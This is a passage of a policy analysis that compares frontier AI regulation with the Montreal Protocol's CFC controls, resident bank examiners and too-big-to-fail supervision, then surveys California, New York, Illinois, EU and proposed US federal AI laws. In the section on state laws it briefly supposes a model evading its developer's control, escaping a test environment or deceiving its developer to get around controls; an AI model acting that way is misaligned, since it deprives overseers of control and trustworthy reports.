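Poorer countries objected that they had done little to cause the problem. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced more than 90 percent of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their use up to a set level for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of complying. Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) reports that rich countries had paid in more than $2.5 billion.

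Finally, the treaty rewarded companies for inventing substitutes. A panel that included industry experts assessed the alternatives to each chemical, and once a good one existed, members could phase out the original. A company that developed a substitute could therefore expect governments to remove the chemical it replaced from the market. DuPont's plans only partly succeeded. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

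### Why countries joined

The treaty involved few companies but many countries, and no court could force a country to join. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett shows that without outside enforcement, only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation, however patient they are. The number depends on the costs and benefits.

Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 2.5 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. No country would cut alone. If three countries cut, each gains 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of them then quits, the other two would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by continuing, so they will stop too. That credible threat keeps all three in. If four countries cut, each gains 1.5, but if one quits, the other three still gain 0.5 each by continuing. They have no reason to stop, so the fourth can quit and get a benefit of 3 at no cost.

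In general, the threat works only if there are no more than 1 + c/d countries, where c is the cost of cutting and d is the benefit that one country's cut brings to each country. In this model, large groups can cooperate fully only when they gain little by it. For example, two hundred countries can cooperate if c is 199 times d, but each country's net gain is then only about half a percent of what it spends.

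The gains from protecting the ozone layer were enormous, so on this reasoning full cooperation should have failed. Barrett attributes its success to the trade penalties. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), he compares joining such a treaty to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others do. An outsider can still trade with most of the world when few countries have joined, but once most have joined, it loses most of its customers and suppliers, and joining becomes its best choice.

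Trade penalties often lack credibility because they also hurt the countries that impose them. Members of the Montreal Protocol feared that CFC production would simply move to non-members, a problem known as leakage, so they had their own reasons to block trade with those countries. Barrett argues that the payments made the penalties fair because poorer countries would not be worse off for joining.

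India's decision to join fits this account. It had planned to expand its CFC industry, but according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members promised payments. When Russia later threatened not to comply, other members hinted at trade restrictions, and Barrett reports that the hint worked. But members never had to impose the trade ban on non-members, and India had two reasons to join, so it is hard to tell how much the penalties achieved on their own.

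Sunstein doubts that the treaty had to overcome a standard collective-action problem at all. He cites estimates by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in 1985 dollars:

| | No limits | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
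| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

For the United States, the benefit of acting alone was about 65 times the cost, so it had no reason to cheat. The EPA had an interest in making the treaty look good, but even a large error in its estimates would leave the benefit well above the cost. These figures explain American enthusiasm better than they explain India's decision to join. The last row also shows that the United States needed other countries to take part, because by 2100 their emissions would have cancelled almost everything it achieved alone.

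### How much small numbers explain

The industry was just as concentrated in the decade before DuPont changed its position, and for most of that time its few producers resisted limits. Concentration may even have helped them do so. Sunstein writes that ICI heavily influenced the British government, which helped lead European opposition. The changes in the mid-1980s were the discovery of the ozone hole and the prospect of profitable substitutes.

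Having few producers did make the later steps easier. There were few factories to count, and one company was large enough that its change of position altered the politics of the whole industry. A handful of companies could also expect to divide the market for substitutes among themselves, which gave them more reason to cooperate. But Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on the differences between producers. Some producers stood to gain more from regulation than others, which allowed what Maxwell and Briscoe call coalitions of "the green and the greedy." Six companies with the same reason to resist might have been harder to persuade than twenty with different interests.

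Barrett calls the Montreal Protocol's starting conditions "unusually favourable." He mentions the harm to all countries, the modest cost of replacing CFCs and that their makers were best placed to produce the replacements, but not how few makers there were. However, in 2009 he recommended a similar treaty for aluminium, partly because ten companies produced more than half of the world's supply and the industry used only two smelting technologies. Having few makers seems to have made the CFC agreement easier to negotiate and check, while substitutes and trade penalties gave companies and countries their reasons to accept it.

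### The CFC-11 breach

The Montreal Protocol has banned nearly all CFC production since 2010. CFC-11, which manufacturers had used in foam, stays in the air for about 50 years. As old foam and equipment leak less of it, the amount in the air should fall at a fairly predictable rate. But the decline slowed from 2013, as the atmospheric scientist Matt Rigby explains in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*.

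Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air measurements by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to estimate that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Yet countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A more detailed simulation suggested that changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the apparent rise. The rest did not seem to come from old products, which pointed to secret production. One outside expert told the Associated Press (2018) that it was "rogue production."

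In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby and colleagues traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions, and the researchers used weather models to work out where the gas had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They couldn't locate the rest because few stations are close enough to other possible sources.

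Press reports linked the gas to small foam manufacturers. Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions were back to about their 2008–2012 level, as Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021. EFCTC, the European fluorocarbon industry association, estimated that the extra emissions accounted for about 1 percent of the chlorine in the upper atmosphere and expected no significant effect on the ozone layer's recovery. The association had an interest in playing down the damage, but the rise in emissions was brief.

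Having few large producers did not prevent this breach. Once legal production ended, anyone with a small chemical plant could supply customers who preferred the old product, and reports from known factories could not show that such a plant existed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Trade penalties against non-members also appear in proposals for AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body certify countries' oversight of AI, and that members ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. Customs officers would have to know how a product was made, not just what it contained, as in the part of the Montreal plan that experts found impracticable.

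AI developers also lack anything like DuPont's substitutes. A refrigerator works without CFCs, but much of what makes a more capable AI model dangerous also makes it valuable, so a company that agrees not to build one has no replacement to sell at five times the price. The nearest equivalent would be a developer that is better at safety than its rivals and supports strict standards because those rivals would struggle to meet them. It might help to pass a safety rule, but it would have less reason to support a capability limit that applied equally to itself.

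Cheating is also harder to detect with AI than with CFCs. Scientists found the secret CFC-11 emissions by measuring air outside China, which required no one's permission. A newly trained model leaves no such trace. Outsiders can sometimes observe the chips and electricity used for training, but they can't tell from these what the model can do.

Although CFC emissions can be detected in the atmosphere, more than five years passed between the rise in emissions and the paper that reported it. The ozone layer changes slowly enough for such a delay to be tolerable, but the same delay would be longer than the entire race between three AI labs in Gan's model, which takes 18 months.

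## The largest banks and their resident examiners

A newly trained AI model is hard to detect from outside the company that built it, so a regulator that wants to learn of one early probably needs people inside. Bank regulators have placed examiners inside banks for decades. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside assessors in AI companies and cited banking as a precedent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that one such team had started work.

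Banking is a mixed precedent. Regulators have agreed on a short list of the banks that could do the most damage and on tougher standards for them, and those banks now hold far more capital than before. But examiners have missed or tolerated serious problems at banks where they worked every day.

### How a bank gets on the list

In 2008, governments rescued large banks because they feared that one collapse would cause others. Since 2011, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, has published a yearly list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy. Its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) contains the same 29 banks as in 2024. Eight are American, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

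The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out a method for scoring banks that central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions agreed on. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border business, ties to other financial firms, the difficulty of replacing the bank's services, and complexity. Regulators measure these categories with thirteen indicators. For each indicator, they divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks, then multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. A bank that scores 300 for size and 150 in each of the other categories has an overall score of (300 + 4 × 150)/5 = 180. Banks that score 130 or more go on the list of global systemically important banks, and supervisors can add others in exceptional cases.

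The score also determines how much extra capital a bank needs. The table combines the Basel Committee's scale with the November 2026 list, as reported in Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026).

| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Banks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 530–629 | 3.5% | 0 |
| 430–529 | 2.5% | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 330–429 | 2.0% | 5 |
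| 230–329 | 1.5% | 7 |
| 130–229 | 1.0% | 16 |

Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, counted in proportion to their riskiness. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a score of 180 needs an extra $10 billion of capital, on top of the 7 percent that the Basel standards set for every bank. If its capital falls below the combined requirement but stays above the 4.5 percent minimum, the rules automatically restrict its dividends and bonuses. The empty top row shows the largest banks how much more capital they would need if they grew further.

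Banks on the list must also issue debt that regulators can convert into equity in a crisis. They must plan for their own orderly closure, and the Financial Stability Board expects better risk management and internal controls from them than from other banks.

The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. It is also relative, so if every bank halved its business, all the scores would stay the same. The method therefore picks out the largest banks, however dangerous or harmless they are. Banks can also influence their own scores. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) found that large banks cut back some activities at the end of the year, when most regulators take the measurements, and that banks with more to gain from a lower score cut back more.

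### From the Basel standards to national law

The Basel Committee cannot make law. Its members promise to adopt its standards at home, and only the national rules bind banks. The committee compares those rules with its standards and publishes grades. In 2014, it graded the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant," but the grade carried no penalty.

Delay has been more common than open refusal. The committee finished its last large set of post-crisis standards in 2017 and told members to apply them from January 2022, then postponed that date by a year during the pandemic. The EU applied most of them in 2025 but put off the part on trading, and Britain chose 2027. Both were watching the United States, where regulators had proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 19 percent. Banks lobbied hard against it. A year later,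 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, outlined a milder version with a 9 percent increase, and regulators adopted neither. A government that moves first may put its own banks at a disadvantage, so regulators have a collective-action problem too.

Some national rules are stricter than the Basel standards. US regulators also calculate the extra capital with a second formula and apply the higher result. A more recent US proposal would revise that formula and adjust it each year for economic growth and inflation, so that requirements would no longer rise just because the economy had grown. Governments also have some power over foreign banks. Since 1991, US law has let the Federal Reserve refuse a foreign bank permission to open a branch if its home country supervises it poorly. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties, since banks from a country with weak supervision can lose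 access to a valuable market.

### What a resident examiner can do

A resident examiner is a government employee who works full-time on a single bank, often in its offices. In the United States, the largest banks have teams from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks. The examiners read internal reports, question staff and check samples of loans and trades. By law, they can examine any part of the bank's business. A bank can show them confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others.

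An examiner who finds a problem usually starts by giving the bank a written finding and a deadline. If the bank does too little, the regulator can lower its confidential rating, which may block it from buying other companies, and then issue a binding order. According to 凤凰网, Julie Andersen Hill, an expert on bank regulation and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that regulators' strongest measures are to make a bank stop an activity, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. US fines can exceed $2 million a day for the worst violations, and obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison.

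Examiners can still miss a lot. In 2012, the OCC had about 65 of them at JPMorgan Chase when traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion on complex bets. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of routine reports. It also found that the OCC had not followed up on repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits or noticed when some reports stopped arriving. A much smaller team at an AI company would depend even more on what the company chose to show it.

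US rules keep most of the examiners' findings secret. This encourages banks to be frank and avoids starting a run, in which customers all withdraw their money at once. But it also prevents outsiders from noticing when a regulator gives a warning and fails to follow up.

### Deference at the New York Fed

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest banks. In 2009, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim's report described a culture too averse to risk to respond quickly to new problems. Some people believed that supervisors had deferred too much to banks, and so had looked less hard for problems and done less to get them fixed. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the quotation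 and he refused, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

The report relied heavily on what staff said after a disaster, and the remark about capture came from one person. Better evidence comes from banks that federal and state examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that federal examiners lowered these banks' ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. Because both groups examined the same banks and their turns were set in advance, differences between the banks can't explain the gap.

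The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Regulatory capture may therefore happen without bribes or job offers. An examiner who worries that strictness will hurt local borrowers may go easy on a bank for reasons that seem public-spirited, and a government that sees its AI companies as national assets could go easy on them for similar reasons.

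### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank was not on the systemic list. It had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, less than a tenth as much as JPMorgan Chase. A 2018 law had raised the asset threshold at which stricter US rules automatically applied, from $50 billion to $250 billion. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later. The government then guaranteed all deposits at both banks, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared more runs.

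Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers, but he also found that supervisors had underestimated its weaknesses as its assets tripled in two years, and had not made it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisory staff described pressure to gather more evidence before acting. Barr was reviewing his own institution and criticising policies that predated him, which is a reason for caution about his account of the Fed's culture, but not about the count of open findings.

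Credit Suisse, which was on the list, failed the same month. Regulators had earlier lowered its extra capital requirement, as GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported. The cut did not mean they thought the bank had become safer, because the score does not measure how likely a bank is to fail. At the end of 2022, the bank's capital was still 14.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, well above the requirement. But after years of scandals and losses, customers had lost confidence and were withdrawing their money.

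Between 2018 and 2022, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews of Credit Suisse and listed 382 points for the bank to act on, 113 of them high or critical risks. However, Swiss law did not allow FINMA to fine banks. In its report on the bank's failure, FINMA asked for that power and for a way to hold individual senior managers responsible.

### When a firm is too big to punish

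A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would do so much harm that people expect the government to rescue it. Because lenders expect a rescue, they charge the bank less interest, and its managers can take more risk at other people's expense. The Basel Committee warns that this makes future trouble more likely. A bank's being too big to fail also weakens its regulators, because their most severe penalty would hurt the public they are supposed to protect.

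This problem grows as the number of firms falls. If one of sixty equal firms closes, each of the others has to take on 1.7 percent more business to serve the closed firm's customers. With six firms, the figure is 20 percent, and with two, the survivor has to double in size. The remaining firms may not have spare capacity, and customers may not be able to switch quickly.

Auditing is a clear example. In 2002, US prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of five firms that audited most large American companies, and it collapsed. Three years later, KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted criminal wrongdoing in selling tax shelters. Prosecutors agreed to put off the case and eventually drop it in return for $456 million and a promise of reform. Losing KPMG would have left big companies with only three firms to choose from.

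In 2012, the British bank HSBC admitted that its weak controls had let drug traffickers launder money, and it agreed to pay $1.9 billion in a similar deal. A 2016 report by the Republican staff of a congressional committee found that senior Justice Department officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because the officials feared that charges would harm the financial system.

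Switzerland had a plan for closing Credit Suisse in an orderly way, with losses falling on shareholders and bondholders. The government instead arranged for UBS, the country's other global bank, to buy it, and supported the deal with public guarantees. The finance minister said that using the plan would probably have triggered an international financial crisis. The rescue left Switzerland with one global bank, whose balance sheet is about twice the country's annual output, so any threat to close UBS is now even harder to believe.

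Regulators can still punish a large firm if they have penalties short of closure. Wells Fargo, for example, is on the systemic list. After its employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank in 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. The limit lasted until June 2025, so the bank missed years of growth, but existing customers kept their accounts.

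### Whether the listed banks became safer

The largest international banks have roughly doubled their capital relative to risk-weighted assets since 2011. In a 2021 evaluation, the Financial Stability Board found that the largest banks' advantage in borrowing costs had shrunk, which suggests that lenders had become less sure that governments would rescue these banks. The Board had helped design the reforms it was evaluating, but it admitted that closing a large bank still posed problems. Credit Suisse's failure in 2023 showed that these problems remained.

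Market prices were less reassuring. In *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, Sarin and Summers (2016) looked at measures such as the volatility of bank shares and the cost of insuring bank debt, and found little evidence that large banks had become safer than before the crisis. One explanation is that the banks' future profits, which also protect them from failure, had become less valuable. Another is that lenders underestimated the danger before 2008, in which case banks could have become safer without market prices improving.

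There is better evidence that close supervision helps. Each regional Federal Reserve bank spends more time on the largest banks in its district, so a bank of a given size gets more attention in a district where it ranks near the top than in one with many larger banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses this difference to measure the effect of supervision. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had more stable results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

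This is the most direct support from banking for the idea that a regulator does better with only a few large firms to watch. But it concerns how much attention each firm gets, so a regulator with more firms and more staff might do equally well.

### Few banks and weak regulators

With only 29 banks on the list, regulators can assess each one separately, adjust its capital requirement and keep a team at its offices. They could not do this for thousands of banks. But concentrating on the largest firms is risky, because Silicon Valley Bank was much smaller and still caused a crisis. Hill also warns that the cost of continuous supervision favours large companies, the same problem that Vipra and Korinek raise about AI rules.

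Having few firms to supervise did not make up for weak powers or a reluctance to use them. FINMA supervised only two global banks and found hundreds of problems at one of them, but it couldn't impose a fine. The Federal Reserve had stronger powers over Silicon Valley Bank but was slow to use them. The assessors in Amodei's proposal would have even less power than FINMA because, as Hill points out, they could investigate and report but not stop a model's training or release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that the company could revoke what authority they have.

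A legislature could give an AI regulator stronger powers without changing the number of developers. Because there are so few developers, the regulator would probably need a penalty that, like the one against Wells Fargo, hurts the company without cutting off its customers. For instance, it could bar a developer from training a more capable model until the developer had fixed a safety problem, while letting it keep running the models that other businesses already depend on.

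## Laws that cover only the largest AI developers

Legislators have so far used one or two numbers to decide which AI developers to regulate, while bank regulators score banks on thirteen indicators to decide which ones need stricter rules. The main number used for AI developers is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Three US states add a revenue test, which the European Union (EU) does not use.

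### Whom the laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of September 2025 was the first of the state laws. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every company that trains such a model has a few basic duties, but most of the law applies only to a "large frontier developer," which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds.

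The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a model below the threshold.

| Law | Applies from | Training operations | Revenue | Incident reports due | Yearly outside audit | Largest fine |
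|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million | within 15 days | no | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million | within 72 hours | no | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | over 10²⁶ | over $500 million | within 72 hours | from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
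| AI Act (EU) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | over 10²⁵ | no test | without undue delay | no | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law and the state's announcement of it name no companies, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out, so any count is an estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI very probably meet both the revenue and training tests. xAI would pass the revenue test even if it earned little itself, because its parent, SpaceX, earns billions. Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba have the revenue and may have done enough training, so the estimate is five to eight companies. Illinois will publish a list of the developers that register, which should settle the count.

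The EU's lower threshold, 10²⁵ operations used in training, covers more models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it, from 12 developers, and the number has probably grown since.

### What the states can demand

The state laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

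A large developer's main duty is to publish a framework for managing these risks and then comply with it. The company decides which capabilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. The state can fine a company that breaks its framework, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But a company can limit what it can be fined for by promising less, and it can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

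The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI expected $13 billion in revenue for 2025, so a $1 million fine would equal about 40 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent would be about $390 million.

None of the three laws gives a state agency the power to stop a release because the model is dangerous. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. However, the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not safety, and the specific penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar requirement.

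Illinois goes furthest on verification. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Since the auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, an audit is more likely to show that a developer broke its commitments than that those commitments were weak.

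Employees are another source of information. California and Illinois protect those who report serious dangers, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found no such provision in New York's law (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Regulators would never hear about some alarming events. A developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. If a model escapes its test environment and hurts nobody, the developer generally has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Reports are exempt from public records laws. California and New York will publish yearly summaries with company names removed, but the laws cover perhaps six companies, so readers may easily guess which one had the incident. The agencies may respond by publishing very little.

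New York's office for running its law made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general has since created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A handful of people can read six companies' frameworks, but they can't do the work of the 65 examiners who were once stationed at JPMorgan Chase alone.

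### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are vague, so the Commission asked 13 independent experts to write a more detailed Code of Practice, using comments from about a thousand participants. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer decides in advance what level of risk is unacceptable, usually has outsiders test its model, and reports to the Commission's AI Office before release.

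Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies, while one that refuses has to persuade the Commission in another way.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went beyond the Act. None of the four Chinese developers in the table of leading companies was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Four of the nine companies in the table, all American, accepted the common safety standard.

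Even five companies from one country couldn't all agree to endorse duties that already bound them. By refusing, Meta gave up an easier way of proving compliance, but it still has to obey the Act. Its refusal therefore did less damage than it would have done to a purely voluntary standard.

The Commission promised signatories some patience in the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that none of the state regulators has. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

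### Who could block a model

In the EU and the three states, a developer can release a model without asking permission. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new drugs this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration does the same for new aircraft designs.

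*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the aviation process to AI. Before a very large training run, a developer would have to apply for authorisation, submitting a timeline, an estimate of the model's capabilities and its security measures. During training, the regulator would list safety requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results, then set conditions for release. There are few such models because only a few companies can afford to train them, and *Certified Safe* counts this small number as an advantage.

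The workload looks manageable. If five to eight companies each submitted four models a year, about the rate at which OpenAI updated GPT-4, the regulator would have 20 to 32 to review, compared with the 50 new drugs the FDA approved in 2024. Review time is a bigger problem, because the FDA's standard target for a new drug is ten months, far longer than recent AI models have stayed in the lead.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals in Congress that would give the federal government power to block models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026.

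The FRONTIER Act began in June as part of a longer draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower bill on July 23. Trahan later revised it to leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The revised version relies on independent organisations to assess developers and sets no binding federal safety standards.

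Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to approval regulation, because developers would need permission before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, much as Amodei proposed in November. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

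The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and Politico published in October, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| Proposal | Who assesses models | Who can stop a release | On what showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The federal government | That the model is dangerous, with no binding standard to measure it against |
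| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The federal government, by withholding approval | None, since the developer has to obtain approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | That the model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | A detailed case that the model poses a catastrophic risk |

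The last column matters most when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, which is usually the case. The MONITOR Act can then keep the model off the market, while Anthropic's draft allows its release even though the developer knows far more about the model than the government does.

### Companies that write their own rules

A small group of developers can also organise more easily against regulation. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Six developers can agree on a lobbying position as easily as on a safety rule. By his argument, the public, which bears most of the risk, is harder to organise because it is a large group.

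Many advocacy groups share this concern. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked that the government, "not AI companies," set binding safety standards. They wrote that existing transparency agreements go only as far as the companies allow.

Anthropic's draft is the clearest case of a company trying to write the rules. It would not require evaluators to have a licence or meet any federal standard. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI objected that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court hearing a request to block a model would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy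 group Encode noted that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model on the market.

The draft would also have overridden the three state laws and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never have set safety standards of its own, so stricter standards would have required another act of Congress. Hashim, a critic of the draft, grants that it improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, such as its rules on security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

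Like Anthropic, OpenAI has offered Congress a proposal, a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's main requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist.

The companies have money to spend on political influence. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, which has many interests besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024. Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored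 the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

These sums show that the leading companies want different laws and so don't act as one lobby, but not what the spending achieved. The history of the RAISE Act is better, though ambiguous, evidence of influence. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

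Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines by 90 percent and aligned most of the text with California's. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports as common knowledge that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the bill for a year and then publicly supported it.

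That sequence fits the theory of capture, but the companies did not get everything they wanted. The final act kept the 72-hour deadline and gave New York a permanent office that can write further reporting rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. A governor might also have wanted matching state laws even without pressure from companies.

California's law supports the objection more directly. According to its findings, the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as best practice, and the law requires what they were already doing. This guards against developers that never wrote a framework or might abandon one, but it adds little to what the leaders already do. Illinois's audits and the newer federal bills go further, so early influence over the template has not prevented stricter legislation.

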